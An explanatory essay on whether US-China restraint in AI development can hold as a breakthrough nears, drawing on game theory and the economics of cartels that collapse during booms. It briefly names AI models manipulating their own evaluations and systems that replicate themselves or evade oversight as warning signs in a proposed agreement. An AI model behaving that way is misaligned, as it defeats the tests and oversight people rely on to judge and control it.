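# Breakdown of mutual restraint when a technological breakthrough appears imminent

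## What is mutual restraint in AI, and what could hold it together?

Mutual restraint in artificial intelligence is an arrangement in which rival companies, or the states behind them, each limit their AI development on condition that the others do too. The usual aim is pacing, which means developing AI no faster than safety work can keep up, instead of racing, which means developing it at full speed. Pacing became a subject of public debate in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for it. Restraint between the United States and China would matter most because the leading developers work in those two countries.

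A limit on AI development hurts a side most when only that side keeps it. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) describes this problem for both countries. If American laboratories slow down and Chinese ones do not, the United States may give up a strategic advantage. If China holds its developers back while believing that American laboratories are advancing in secret, it has every reason to break the agreed limit. Wagman concludes that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

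### What the rivals could limit

Rivals could agree to limit training runs, the long computations that produce new models. An agreement could cap the computation used in a single run, or require a pause for testing before a larger one. The rivals could instead limit computing power by capping the number of specialised chips each side owns or the size of its data centres. Chips and data centres are physical and use a lot of electricity, so an outsider has some chance of counting them.

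Automated AI research, in which AI systems design and build their successors, is much harder to monitor because it happens on a company's own machines. It is also the activity most likely to speed up other advances in AI. Deployment, meaning the release or use of a finished model, is easy to see when it is public, but a state that promises only not to deploy can keep building in private. Such a promise does little to prevent a breakthrough, which here means an AI capability that the rivals believe would change the balance of power between them.

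Wagman would have the two governments agree to slow or stop specified development steps when certain warning signs appear, and otherwise leave the general speed of development alone. Examples of these signs are rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their own evaluations, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. Such an agreement is easier to negotiate than a permanent speed limit. But its limits would first apply when a powerful capability is already close, so the two sides would have no record of complying with them under easier conditions.

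The United States restricts the AI chips that China can buy to hold China back, and it offers no matching limit on itself, so these export controls are not mutual restraint.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

By early December 2026 the two governments had a dialogue on AI, an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and a spoken understanding about military decisions. Neither had announced a binding limit on how capable an AI system may become.

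The current talks stem from a May 2026 summit in Beijing, where the United States and China agreed to start a new round of discussions on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Each government suspected that calls for restraint were meant to help its rival. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), President Trump at first dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, while the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to give it to the United States.

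China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on September 24. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a further exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text was almost identical, but used "AI" instead of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents the channel should be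 used for, or what each side would have to tell the other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave some details of the plan in a speech in New York on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and accounts differ on what they agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasized their disagreement and reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.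 relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against security risks and for AI to always remain under human control.

The next day, Bessent reported the most definite result, an agreement between the leaders that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting contains no such commitment. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) observed that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how the rule would work. The rule covers only the use of AI in war, so a state could obey it fully while racing to build the most powerful system it can. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days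 before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened the chip restrictions, including on computing power that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why an agreement would have to enforce itself

A government can impose a rule on every laboratory in its country and punish those that break it, but no authority can do the same to the United States and China. Both hold vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, and no international court has a police force to send against either. If the two governments agreed on a limit, the agreement would have to be self-enforcing, meaning each would keep it only because it expected to lose more than it gained by breaking it.

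Game theorists study this situation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate and neither can bind the other. In the version below, two states choose between complying with a limit and racing. Each cell gives State A's payoff, then State B's. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better.

| | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
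| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by complying. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by complying. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have gotten 3 under the limit. Trust does not help, because the more confident A is that B will comply, the more confident A can be of getting 5 by racing.

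Repetition can change the outcome, because states that face the same choice again and again can make their future compliance depend on what the other does now. The simplest such plan is the "grim trigger", in which each state complies until the other defects once, then races forever. A defector gains in one period but is worse off in every later period than if both had kept complying.

Three quantities determine whether the threat is enough. The temptation is the immediate gain from defecting while the other side still complies, here 5 − 3 = 2. The punishment is what the defector loses later, here 3 − 1 = 2 in each following period. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period ahead is worth today. It is lower when a government is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last another period.

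Write *c* for the payoff when both comply, *r* for the payoff when both race, and *d* for the payoff from defecting against a side that complies. Complying for ever is worth *c* + δ*c* + δ²*c* and so on, which adds up to *c* / (1 − δ). Defecting now brings *d* once and *r* in every period afterwards, which adds up to *d* + δ*r* / (1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good when

*d* − *c* ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (*c* − *r*).

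The agreement holds as long as the one-period gain from defection does not exceed the discounted future loss. With the payoffs in the table and δ = 0.8, δ / (1 − δ) equals 4, so the discounted future loss is 4 × 2 = 8, well above the gain of 2. With the same payoffs, the agreement would hold unless δ fell below one half.

A period is roughly the time a defector has before the other side finds out and responds, so slower detection increases the gain from cheating and delays the penalty.

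No threat in this game is harsher than permanent racing, so if the condition fails, no other plan of rewards and penalties can keep both sides complying in every period. Real states have further means, such as sanctions or sabotage, which would add to the right-hand side of the condition. Repetition also supports restraint only if the two sides don't know which round is the last. If they do know, both will defect in that round because no punishment can follow. Compliance in the round before then earns nothing either, and the agreement unravels back to the start.

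### When each side would rather comply

A state that races alone towards an AI system it cannot control may harm itself along with everyone else. The prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does best by racing while its rival holds back, may therefore be the wrong model for AI. Suppose this danger cuts the payoff for racing against a complying rival from 5 to 2 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. Each side now prefers to comply if the other complies, since 3 is more than 2, and to race if the other races, since 1 is more than 0.

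This is the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides comply and one in which both race. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. If A believes B will comply with probability *q*, A's average payoff is 3*q* from complying and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so A should comply when *q* is at least one half.

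The required confidence depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If the payoff for complying alone is −10 instead of 0, A needs to be about 92 percent sure that B will comply. Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A government that holds this view may sincerely prefer joint restraint but still race because of a modest doubt that its rival will comply, which is called defensive defection.

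The two games call for different remedies. In an assurance game, each side only needs to be convinced that the other will comply. Meetings, shared testing methods and an incident channel could all help with that once there was a limit to comply with. In a prisoner's dilemma, those measures don't reduce the temptation to cheat, and only the credible prospect of a later loss can deter it. Wagman's proposal draws on both remedies. It starts with an assurance argument, that neither government gains from losing control of systems that replicate themselves or evade oversight. It also calls for cheating to be detectable and to leave the cheater worse off, which would hardly be necessary if neither side were tempted.

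### What changes when a breakthrough seems near

A prisoner's dilemma can become an assurance game when it is repeated. In the earlier example with δ = 0.8, each state might choose once between two plans, the grim trigger and permanent racing. If both follow the trigger, each gets 15 over the whole future. If both race, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 5 + 4 = 9 and the other gets 4. Each state therefore does best by matching its rival's plan, and following the trigger is the better choice if it sees more than about a 14 percent chance that its rival will do the same.

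Now suppose that both sides come to believe a breakthrough is near, and that whoever defects in this period stands to gain much more than before. Raise only that payoff and keep everything else fixed:

| Payoff from defecting now | Temptation | Discounted future loss | Confidence in the rival needed to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 14% |
| 8 | 5 | 8 | 25% |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 50% |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
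| 12 | 9 | 8 | no level is enough |

At a payoff of 12, the basic condition fails and the agreement cannot last. At 10, the condition still holds, but a state will race if it thinks its rival has slightly less than an even chance of complying. So the agreement can break down even when both governments would do better by keeping it.

The table favors restraint by holding the future loss at 8, because a breakthrough might shrink that loss as well. If it gave one side a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, the loser would have little means of punishing it. Shared danger could instead strengthen restraint, by making the breakthrough worth less to a side that rushes to get it. When one side believes a breakthrough is close, does the temptation outgrow the expected loss and so break the basic condition? If so, could anything agreed beforehand prevent that? Economists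 have studied a version of this problem in price-fixing cartels. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner showed in 1986 that a boom in demand can make collusion harder to sustain.

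## Why is a cartel hardest to hold together when cheating pays most?

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to charge more than they would if they competed. Any member could earn more in the short run by undercutting the rest, and no court will enforce the agreement. Price-fixing is illegal in the United States and the European Union, and members of the legal international cartels before the Second World War generally assumed that their contracts were unenforceable. A cartel therefore has to be self-enforcing, as would an AI limit between the United States and China.

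Rotemberg and Saloner argued in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984) that cartels are often in greater danger when business is good. (A supergame is a game that the same players repeat.) The folklore of industrial economics had held that cartels fail in recessions, when firms with high fixed costs and idle plants become desperate for customers. The final version of the paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986), is now a standard reference in the study of collusion.

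### How the model works

In the model, *N* identical firms sell the same product. Every unit costs the same to make, and any one firm could supply the whole market. At the start of each period, the firms see how strong demand is and then set their prices simultaneously. Customers buy from the cheapest firm, and every firm learns what the others charged. Demand is independent across periods, so a boom today doesn't change the chance of one tomorrow.

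The firms collude under a grim trigger. If one of them undercuts the agreed price, they all sell at cost from the next period on and make no profit. The threat is credible because a firm whose rivals sell at cost cannot earn more by charging a different price.

Suppose each of *N* firms earns π in a period when all of them keep to the agreed price. A firm that slightly undercuts that price takes the whole market and earns almost *N*π, so it gains about (*N* − 1)π by cheating. That gain is about π with two firms and 4π with five. In a boom π rises, and the gain from cheating rises in proportion.

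The punishment, *K*, is the future loss from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoff after a breakdown set to zero:

*K* = [δ / (1 − δ)] × (average collusive profit per firm),

where δ is again the discount factor. Only the average enters the formula, because a firm that cheats today will miss good periods and bad ones in their usual mix. *K* is therefore the same in a boom as in a slump. Collusion holds in a given period if

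(*N* − 1)π ≤ *K*.

Only the left side grows with demand. Suppose the firms try to charge the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit. If demand varies enough, the temptation at that price exceeds *K* whenever demand is above a certain level.

The cartel survives when demand passes the cutoff. All its members see the boom and can work out that the monopoly price would invite cheating, so they settle on a lower price at which each earns exactly *K* / (*N* − 1). At that price a firm would gain less by taking the whole market, and the threatened punishment is just enough to deter it. The stronger the demand, the lower the price must be to hold profits at this level, so prices fall as demand rises. Rotemberg and Saloner call this a price war, although no firm has cheated or been punished.

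### A worked example

Suppose two firms have a discount factor of 0.55. At the monopoly price, each earns 10 in a slack period and 30 in a boom, and the two are equally likely. If the firms always charged that price, each would earn 20 per period on average, so a firm that cheated would lose future profits worth (0.55 / 0.45) × 20, or about 24.4. The monopoly price holds in a slack period, when cheating gains a firm only 10, but fails in a boom, when cheating gains it 30.

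It might seem that the firms could hold their boom profit to 24.4 and stop there. But boom profits are part of what a cheater stands to lose, so cutting them weakens the punishment too. If each firm earns 24.4 in booms, the average profit falls to 17.2 and the punishment to 21.0. If the firms cut their boom profit to 21.0, the punishment falls to 19.0, and so on. The process stops at a boom profit *x* that equals the punishment it supports:

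*x* = (0.55 / 0.45) × (10 + *x*) / 2, which gives *x* ≈ 15.7.

Each firm can therefore earn about 15.7 in a boom, roughly half the monopoly profit, even though the original punishment fell short of the temptation by less than a fifth. The firms can still sustain the slack-period profit of 10, since it is below 15.7. A cartel that could choose only between the monopoly price and open competition would do worse.

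The result is very sensitive to patience:

| Discount factor | Highest sustainable boom profit per firm |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 0.52 | 11.8 |
| 0.55 | 15.7 |
| 0.58 | 22.3 |
| 0.60 | 30.0 |

With a discount factor of 0.60 or above, the two firms can charge the monopoly price in every period. Below 0.50, they cannot collude at all, even when demand is slack. Two firms facing constant demand would also need a discount factor of at least 0.50, so the fluctuations in this example hurt only cartels with discount factors between 0.50 and 0.60. Larger cartels need higher discount factors. Three firms need at least two thirds even if demand never changes, because each could triple its profit by cheating.

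The monopoly price fails when the profit at the peak is large relative to the average, because a cheater takes the peak profit and gives up the average profit in later periods. In the example, the peak is 1.5 times the average, but at a discount factor of 0.55 the monopoly price holds only up to a ratio of 1.22. If each firm instead earned 30 in every period, the punishment would be 36.7 and the monopoly price would hold, so a large profit is not enough by itself to make it fail. Rotemberg and Saloner noted that a government that smoothed out booms might therefore help cartels to collude all the time.

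### When a cheater cannot take the whole market

The result is clearest when a cheater can serve every customer at constant cost. Rotemberg and Saloner also worked through a case with five firms, a discount factor of 0.7, and costs that rise with output. As before, the cartel's price rises with demand up to the cutoff and then falls, but in the strongest booms it starts to rise again. A cheater would stop expanding once the cost of another unit reached the price, so further growth in demand would not increase the sales it could take.

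When firms set quantities instead of prices, a boom does not always increase the temptation to cheat. Rotemberg and Saloner give an example in which a boom reduces it, though a boom always increases it when demand and costs are linear.

Limited capacity has a similar effect. In a model by Robert Staiger and Frank Wolak (1992), firms build capacity before they know how strong demand will be. If demand then turns out so high that the whole industry cannot meet it at the monopoly price, no firm gains by cheating, because none has anything extra to sell. Knittel and Lepore (2006) point out in *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels* that limited capacity also weakens the punishment for cheating, because firms with little capacity cannot flood the market in response. They found that cartels do best with low capacity when capacity is expensive and with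 high capacity when it is cheap.

### When today's demand tells firms about the future

The assumption that demand is independent over time matters a great deal because it makes the punishment for cheating the same in every period. John Haltiwanger and Joseph Harrington (1991) replaced it with a regular demand cycle that all firms can foresee. In their model, the temptation to cheat still depends on current demand, but the punishment depends on future demand.

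Suppose two firms each earn 10, 20, 30 and 20 at the monopoly price in successive periods, after which the cycle repeats, and let the discount factor be 0.65. These numbers are invented, but they show the mechanism:

| Phase of the cycle | Temptation | Future loss | Future loss ÷ temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trough | 10 | 40.1 | 4.0 |
| Rising | 20 | 41.7 | 2.1 |
| Peak | 30 | 34.2 | 1.1 |
| Falling | 20 | 32.6 | 1.6 |

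The temptation is 20 both when demand is rising and when it is falling, but a firm that cheats while demand is rising loses its share of the coming peak's profits. Once demand is falling, the firm has already collected that share, and the first profits it would lose are the low ones of the slump. Haltiwanger and Harrington therefore concluded that, at the same level of current demand, a cartel can sustain prices at least as high when demand is growing as when it is shrinking. In the example, collusion is most fragile at the peak, where the temptation is greatest and demand is about to fall. If the discount factor dropped to 0.60, the future loss at the peak would be about 27, too little to deter cheating, while collusion would still hold in the other three phases.

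Real booms usually last for a while and end at a time nobody can predict. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.55, suppose that a boom or a slack spell continues into the next period nine times out of ten. A firm that cheats in a boom then expects to lose mostly boom profits, so the punishment rises from 24.4 to 32.3. That exceeds the temptation of 30, so the cartel can keep the monopoly price during the boom.

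Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger (1997) reached a similar conclusion with a model in which the growth rate of demand switches at random between fast and slow. If fast growth tends to persist, the cartel sustains higher prices during fast growth, because a firm that cheated would lose more future profit. Rotemberg and Saloner had already remarked that firms might collude in a boom if they knew that future demand would also be high.

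But persistence does not always protect the cartel. Michihiro Kandori (1991) found that for a class of demand shocks in which today's level influences tomorrow's, the cartel still has to cut its price when demand is strong. Knittel and Lepore attribute this to the fading influence of current demand, which leaves members expecting much the same distant future in a boom as in a slump. A boom thus threatens a cartel when demand is high compared with what members expect afterwards, and much less when they expect the boom to last.

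### When firms cannot see each other's prices

In all of these models, firms immediately learn what their rivals have done. Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) studied a cartel whose members see only the market price, not each other's output. A low price may mean customers are buying less or a rival is secretly selling more.

If cartel members ignored low prices, a firm could cheat without being punished. They therefore agree to compete for a while whenever the price drops below a set level, whatever the cause. This threat stops every member from cheating. A bad enough slump still starts a price war, even though the members all know that nobody cheated, because if they let it pass, a firm could cheat the next time and blame the market.

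*Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2002) contrasts Rotemberg and Saloner's model, in which demand shocks are visible and the cartel adjusts its price without a price war, with models in which bad shocks are hidden and actual price wars follow. The paper also examines a market where prices are public but each firm's costs are known only to itself. A firm with unusually low costs is the most tempted to undercut, especially when demand is high. If the firms are impatient, the cartel may therefore have to let such a firm charge a lower price in booms, so Rotemberg and Saloner's result still holds with this kind of private information.

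Rotemberg and Saloner predict low cartel prices when everyone can see that demand is high. Haltiwanger and Harrington predict low prices when demand is about to fall. Green and Porter predict price wars after bad news that firms cannot tell apart from cheating. Economists have compared these predictions with the histories of real cartels.

### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

The most thoroughly studied cartel is the Joint Executive Committee, a group of three to five American railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It operated from 1880 to 1886, before federal antitrust law, and openly set official rates and allotted traffic among its members. Its main rivals were Great Lakes ships, which could not sail in winter because of ice.

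Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data on prices and quantities to test whether the railroads had switched between colluding and competing. He estimated demand and pricing together and rejected the hypothesis that ordinary changes in demand and costs could explain the price movements without a switch. His theory with Green implied that collusion would break down when demand was unexpectedly low, but he found no sign of this in his estimates.

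Rotemberg and Saloner argued that the episode supported their theory. They compared Porter's index of how far the railroads departed from the agreement with yearly figures for traffic and demand. In the table below, the harvest is the national grain harvest, rescaled so that 1880 equals 100.

| Year | Departure from the agreement | Wheat sent by rail, Chicago to New York (million bushels) | Days lakes closed, April to December | Harvest |
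|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0.00 | 4.13 | 35 | 100 |
| 1881 | 0.44 | 7.68 | 69 | 76 |
| 1882 | 0.21 | 2.39 | 35 | 100 |
| 1883 | 0.00 | 2.59 | 58 | 97 |
| 1884 | 0.40 | 5.90 | 58 | 110 |
| 1885 | 0.67 | 5.12 | 61 | 111 |
| 1886 | 0.06 | 2.21 | 50 | 105 |

The worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the years in which the railroads carried the most wheat. Low prices could have caused the heavy traffic, so Rotemberg and Saloner looked at two causes of demand that the railroads did not control, the length of time the lakes were closed to shipping and the size of the harvest. The lakes stayed closed longest in 1881 and 1885, which left shippers more dependent on rail. In 1883 they were closed as long as in 1884 but there was no price war, which Rotemberg and Saloner attribute to the smaller harvest.

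The argument is suggestive, but it rests on seven yearly observations and is not quite even-handed. The smallest harvest of the period was in 1881, when there was a price war. Rotemberg and Saloner explain that year by the ice and 1883 by the harvest.

Rotemberg and Saloner also noted that two of the price wars began around January, months before anyone could know how long the lakes would stay closed. They suspect that the railroads judged this from the thickness of the ice. A railroad that expected the cartel to break down in the spring had little reason to hold its price in January, since its rivals would soon be competing whether it cheated or not. Merchants who could store grain made matters worse by holding back shipments until the war came. If this account is right, expecting a breakdown was enough to bring it forward, and the same reasoning applies well beyond railroads.

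Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tested the two theories against each other on the railroad data and found some support for Green and Porter. He allowed both demand and price wars to persist over time, and found that random shocks to demand set off the wars. Unusual movements in individual railroads' market shares, which might have been signs of cheating, did little to explain the wars.

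Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, found a better way to separate expected from unexpected demand. They collected 328 weeks of spot and futures prices for corn in Chicago and New York. A futures price reflects what traders expected, so the gap between it and the later spot price measures their surprise. Mariuzzo and Walsh then asked what predicted whether the railroads would keep to the recommended rate the following week. The railroads did so about three quarters of the time.

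Surprises affected the cartel's stability, but the expected seasonal cycle did not. When the New York corn price exceeded expectations by one standard deviation, the chance of instability rose by about 3 percentage points at first and about 15 points in the long run. Mariuzzo and Walsh read this as support for Green and Porter, because a railroad that saw a boom in New York but had not shared in the gains could not tell whether its partners had taken them.

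The railroad data fit Green and Porter's model imperfectly, because price wars in that model follow slumps and this shock was a jump in prices. Rotemberg and Saloner's model doesn't fit well either, since its firms see a boom before they set prices and adjust without a price war. The data best support the role of imperfect information, with both bad and good news able to create suspicion.

While the cartel was stable, the railroads' markups varied with the expected demand cycle. Mariuzzo and Walsh found that markups were higher when demand was about to grow, as Haltiwanger and Harrington predict. In an earlier study of the same cartel, *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, Lobato and Walsh (1994) found that the approach of the lakes' reopening, when the railroads would lose customers to ships, helped to explain cuts in the official rate. The cartel appears to have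 managed expected changes by adjusting its price and to have broken down after unexpected ones.

### Cement, cars and road building

Cement was a textbook example of a cartel that broke up in recessions, so Rotemberg and Saloner checked its prices. They compared yearly growth in the real price of cement with growth in American national output from 1947 to 1981. When output grew one percentage point faster, the cement price grew between 0.4 and 0.9 points more slowly, depending on the price index they used to adjust for inflation. The price rose in the recession years 1954 and 1958 and fell in the recoveries of 1955 and 1959.

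This contradicts the folklore and agrees with their theory, but the evidence is indirect. The regressions do not include cement makers' costs or capacity, and a falling price in a boom does not show that the firms were colluding.

Timothy Bresnahan (1981) compared competitive and collusive models of car pricing for 1954, 1955 and 1956. The competitive model fitted 1955, a boom year in which the economy's output grew 7 percent and car production grew 45 percent. The collusive model fitted the weaker years, 1954 and 1956. Rotemberg and Saloner count this single episode as evidence for their model, although a complete switch to competition matches the version in which firms must collude fully or not at all.

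They also compared 20 manufacturing industries, using wages relative to product prices as a rough measure of how far firms cut prices when employment rose. Wages rose relative to prices when employment was high in 7 of the 10 more concentrated industries, as the theory suggests, but in only 3 of the 10 less concentrated ones. With so few industries, a difference of that size could arise by chance almost one time in ten.

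A later study of bid-rigging in highway construction found a similar pattern. Srabana Gupta (2001) found that average bids fell when employment increased, according to Levenstein and Suslow's (2006) survey of empirical research on cartels, *What Determines Cartel Success?*

### How long cartels last

Economists have also studied when cartels end, using large samples. The average lifetime in these samples ranges from 3.7 to 10 years, though many cartels fail within a year and some last for decades. Lifetimes don't test Rotemberg and Saloner's model well, because the cartel in their model responds to a boom by lowering its price and stays together. They don't test Green and Porter's model well either, because a temporary price war can look like the end of a cartel that is still working.

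The results that Levenstein and Suslow collected do not agree on a single pattern:

- Andrew Dick (1996) studied 125 American export cartels that operated legally between 1918 and 1965. They were more likely to end during downturns that firms could anticipate, and unanticipated swings made no difference. This is closest to Haltiwanger and Harrington.
- Valerie Suslow, in a study of 71 international cartels between 1920 and 1939, found that departures of demand from its trend shortened their lives. The effect was larger than that of industry structure or of the way the cartel was organised. Her result favours theories in which uncertainty does the damage, such as Green and Porter's.
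- Steven Webb (1982) found that German cartels before the First World War came through downturns intact, partly by selling their surplus cheaply abroad. He quotes an account of the recoveries that followed, in which the more successful entrepreneurs grew tired of the cartels' restrictions and tried to escape them. That is very near to Rotemberg and Saloner's reasoning.
- Alexis Jacquemin and colleagues (1981) found that Japanese export cartels lasted less long where demand grew faster. Fast growth might raise the temptation to cheat, but it also attracts new competitors, so the finding does not clearly favour either explanation.

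In 19 detailed case studies, Levenstein and Suslow found that the business cycle seemed to matter little. Only one cartel, in international steel, reportedly collapsed because of a visible shock to demand. Cartels failed most often because outsiders entered the market or because members could not agree on new terms when conditions changed, including changes in technology. Cheating only occasionally caused a collapse. These cases suggest that the temptation to cheat does not fully explain why cartels fail, although the threat of punishment may have kept cheating rare.

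In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They estimated the risk that a cartel would end in a given year, separating cartels that prosecutors broke up from those that failed on their own. About a third of the cartels had a rule for compensating members whose sales differed from their quota, and these were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels whose members retaliated against suspected cheating were significantly more likely to fail.

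The finding about retaliation does not refute theories of collusion, because they rely on punishment that firms threaten but seldom have to use. Retaliation may also be a symptom of a cartel that was already failing. But the finding casts doubt on Green and Porter's account, in which price wars are a routine part of sustaining a cartel and the cartel recovers from them.

Visible swings in economic output had no effect on these cartels, and departures from the trend had only a marginal one. Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, caution that this sample came from years of unusual economic calm. They therefore assembled the records of 524 cartels that the US Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. The 247 price-fixing cartels with complete enough records were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high. High interest rates lower the discount factor,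 so this finding supports the part of the theory that all the rival models share. Every modern sample is limited because it contains only cartels that prosecutors caught, and the prosecution itself ended many of them.

### Collusion in the laboratory

Experiments avoid that problem because the researcher sets the payoffs and can observe every choice. Typically, volunteers play the same game repeatedly for money, with a known chance after each round that the game will continue. This chance serves as the discount factor, and Pedro Dal Bó (2005) and Lisa Bruttel (2009) confirmed that it affects how much players collude. Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette (2011) found that players are more likely to learn to collude when collusion pays much more than competition and the game is likely to continue.

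Robert Feinberg and Christopher Snyder (2002) added changes in demand. According to Levenstein and Suslow, downturns the players could see had little effect on collusion, while bad shocks they could not see undermined it. The result supports Green and Porter and agrees with the railroad evidence that firms cope better with a change they can see than with one they might mistake for cheating. It is less relevant to Rotemberg and Saloner, whose central prediction concerns a visible rise in the gain from cheating.

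## Does the cartel result apply to an approaching AI breakthrough?

Like a boom in demand, an approaching AI breakthrough raises what a side can gain by cheating now. It differs from a boom in most other ways, and most of those differences make restraint harder to sustain.

The firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's model can adjust their price to a boom because they all see it. Rivals in AI may not share such knowledge. One laboratory may learn that it is close to a breakthrough months before anyone else does, or wrongly believe that it is close. The two sides would then have no common estimate on which to base new terms. Rotemberg and Saloner add that when a cartel can only collude fully or compete, its members will compete in a boom if they expect each other to. Rivals whose AI agreement had no provision for relaxing the limit would face much the same problem, since they could only keep the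 limit or abandon it.

A breakthrough may also change the balance of power permanently, whereas a boom ends. A lasting boom can strengthen a cartel, but only because the firms that keep colluding share its profits. The gains from a breakthrough would go mainly to whoever achieved it, so the longer those gains last, the greater the temptation to abandon restraint.

The gain from cheating comes later than it does in a cartel, which favours restraint. A firm that undercuts a cartel wins customers at once, whereas a state that attempts a breakout, an all-out push for the breakthrough in breach of the agreement, has to wait for its gain and may never get it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a game-theoretic study of technology races, draws a related contrast between building more of an existing weapon and developing a new one. Each extra warship strengthens a navy, but a country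 that has almost built its first nuclear weapon has gained very little. Stafford and Trager think the AI race is closer to the nuclear case, although partial progress in AI does have commercial and military uses.

The largest difference is that a cartel can always punish a cheating firm by selling at cost, whereas a threat to resume racing deters a leader only while the other side could still catch up. Stafford and Trager argue that a leader therefore cannot credibly promise to keep paying a laggard to stay out of the race. The laggard foresees that the payments will stop once it is too far behind to be a threat, so it refuses the deal at the start.

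### Why innovation weakens collusion

An AI breakthrough is more like an innovation by a firm than like a boom. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, argues that collusion is difficult when one firm may make a drastic innovation that drives its rival out of the market. This prospect makes future collusion less valuable and limits how much rivals can hurt a firm that cheats.

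In their model, two firms share a market equally and follow the grim trigger. In each later period there is a chance ρ that one of them, either with equal probability, makes the drastic innovation and takes the market. If a firm cheats on the agreed price, it doubles its profit once and then earns nothing unless it innovates. Cheating doesn't change its chance of innovating, so the prize for innovation is worth the same to a firm that cheats and a firm that complies, and it cancels out of the comparison. What remains is a stream of collusive profits that survives each period with probability 1 − ρ, as if the discount factor had fallen from δ to δ(1 − ρ). Two firms need a discount factor of at least one half to collude, so the condition becomes

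δ ≥ 1 / [2(1 − ρ)].

The required discount factor is 0.50 with no innovation, 0.56 when ρ is 10 percent, 0.71 when ρ is 30 percent and 1 when ρ is 50 percent. At 50 percent, collusion is therefore impossible for any firm that discounts the future at all. The same condition applies if the innovator is an outsider who would wipe out both firms. By analogy, two governments could find it hard to restrain each other if they expected a third party to make the breakthrough first.

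The price-fixing model probably understates how hard it would be to maintain restraint in AI. Its firms collude on prices but remain free to innovate, whereas an AI agreement would limit the research itself. A state that broke the agreement would therefore improve its own chance of winning the prize, so the prize would no longer cancel out when the state compared breaking the agreement with keeping it.

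Ivaldi and colleagues also discuss markets in which customers benefit from using the same product as everyone else, as with software. A firm that undercuts its rival may win the whole market and keep it, which both increases the gain from cheating and weakens retaliation. Large factories can have a similar effect, because once a firm has built one, its competitors may have no choice but to adapt. Kai-Uwe Kühn found in a merger case involving the paper maker UPM-Kymmene that firms could not collude on capacity if demand was constant and plants never wore out. If demand grows or plants wear out, firms have to keep building, which gives the others new chances to retaliate. A lead in AI would be easier to punish if it also wore off.

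Ivaldi and colleagues consider collusion on research and development itself very unlikely, because research is hard to monitor and its results are uncertain and slow to appear. All three problems apply to AI. But their report concerns firms that coordinate without an open agreement because antitrust law forbids one, whereas states can negotiate in public, write down what counts as a violation and admit inspectors.

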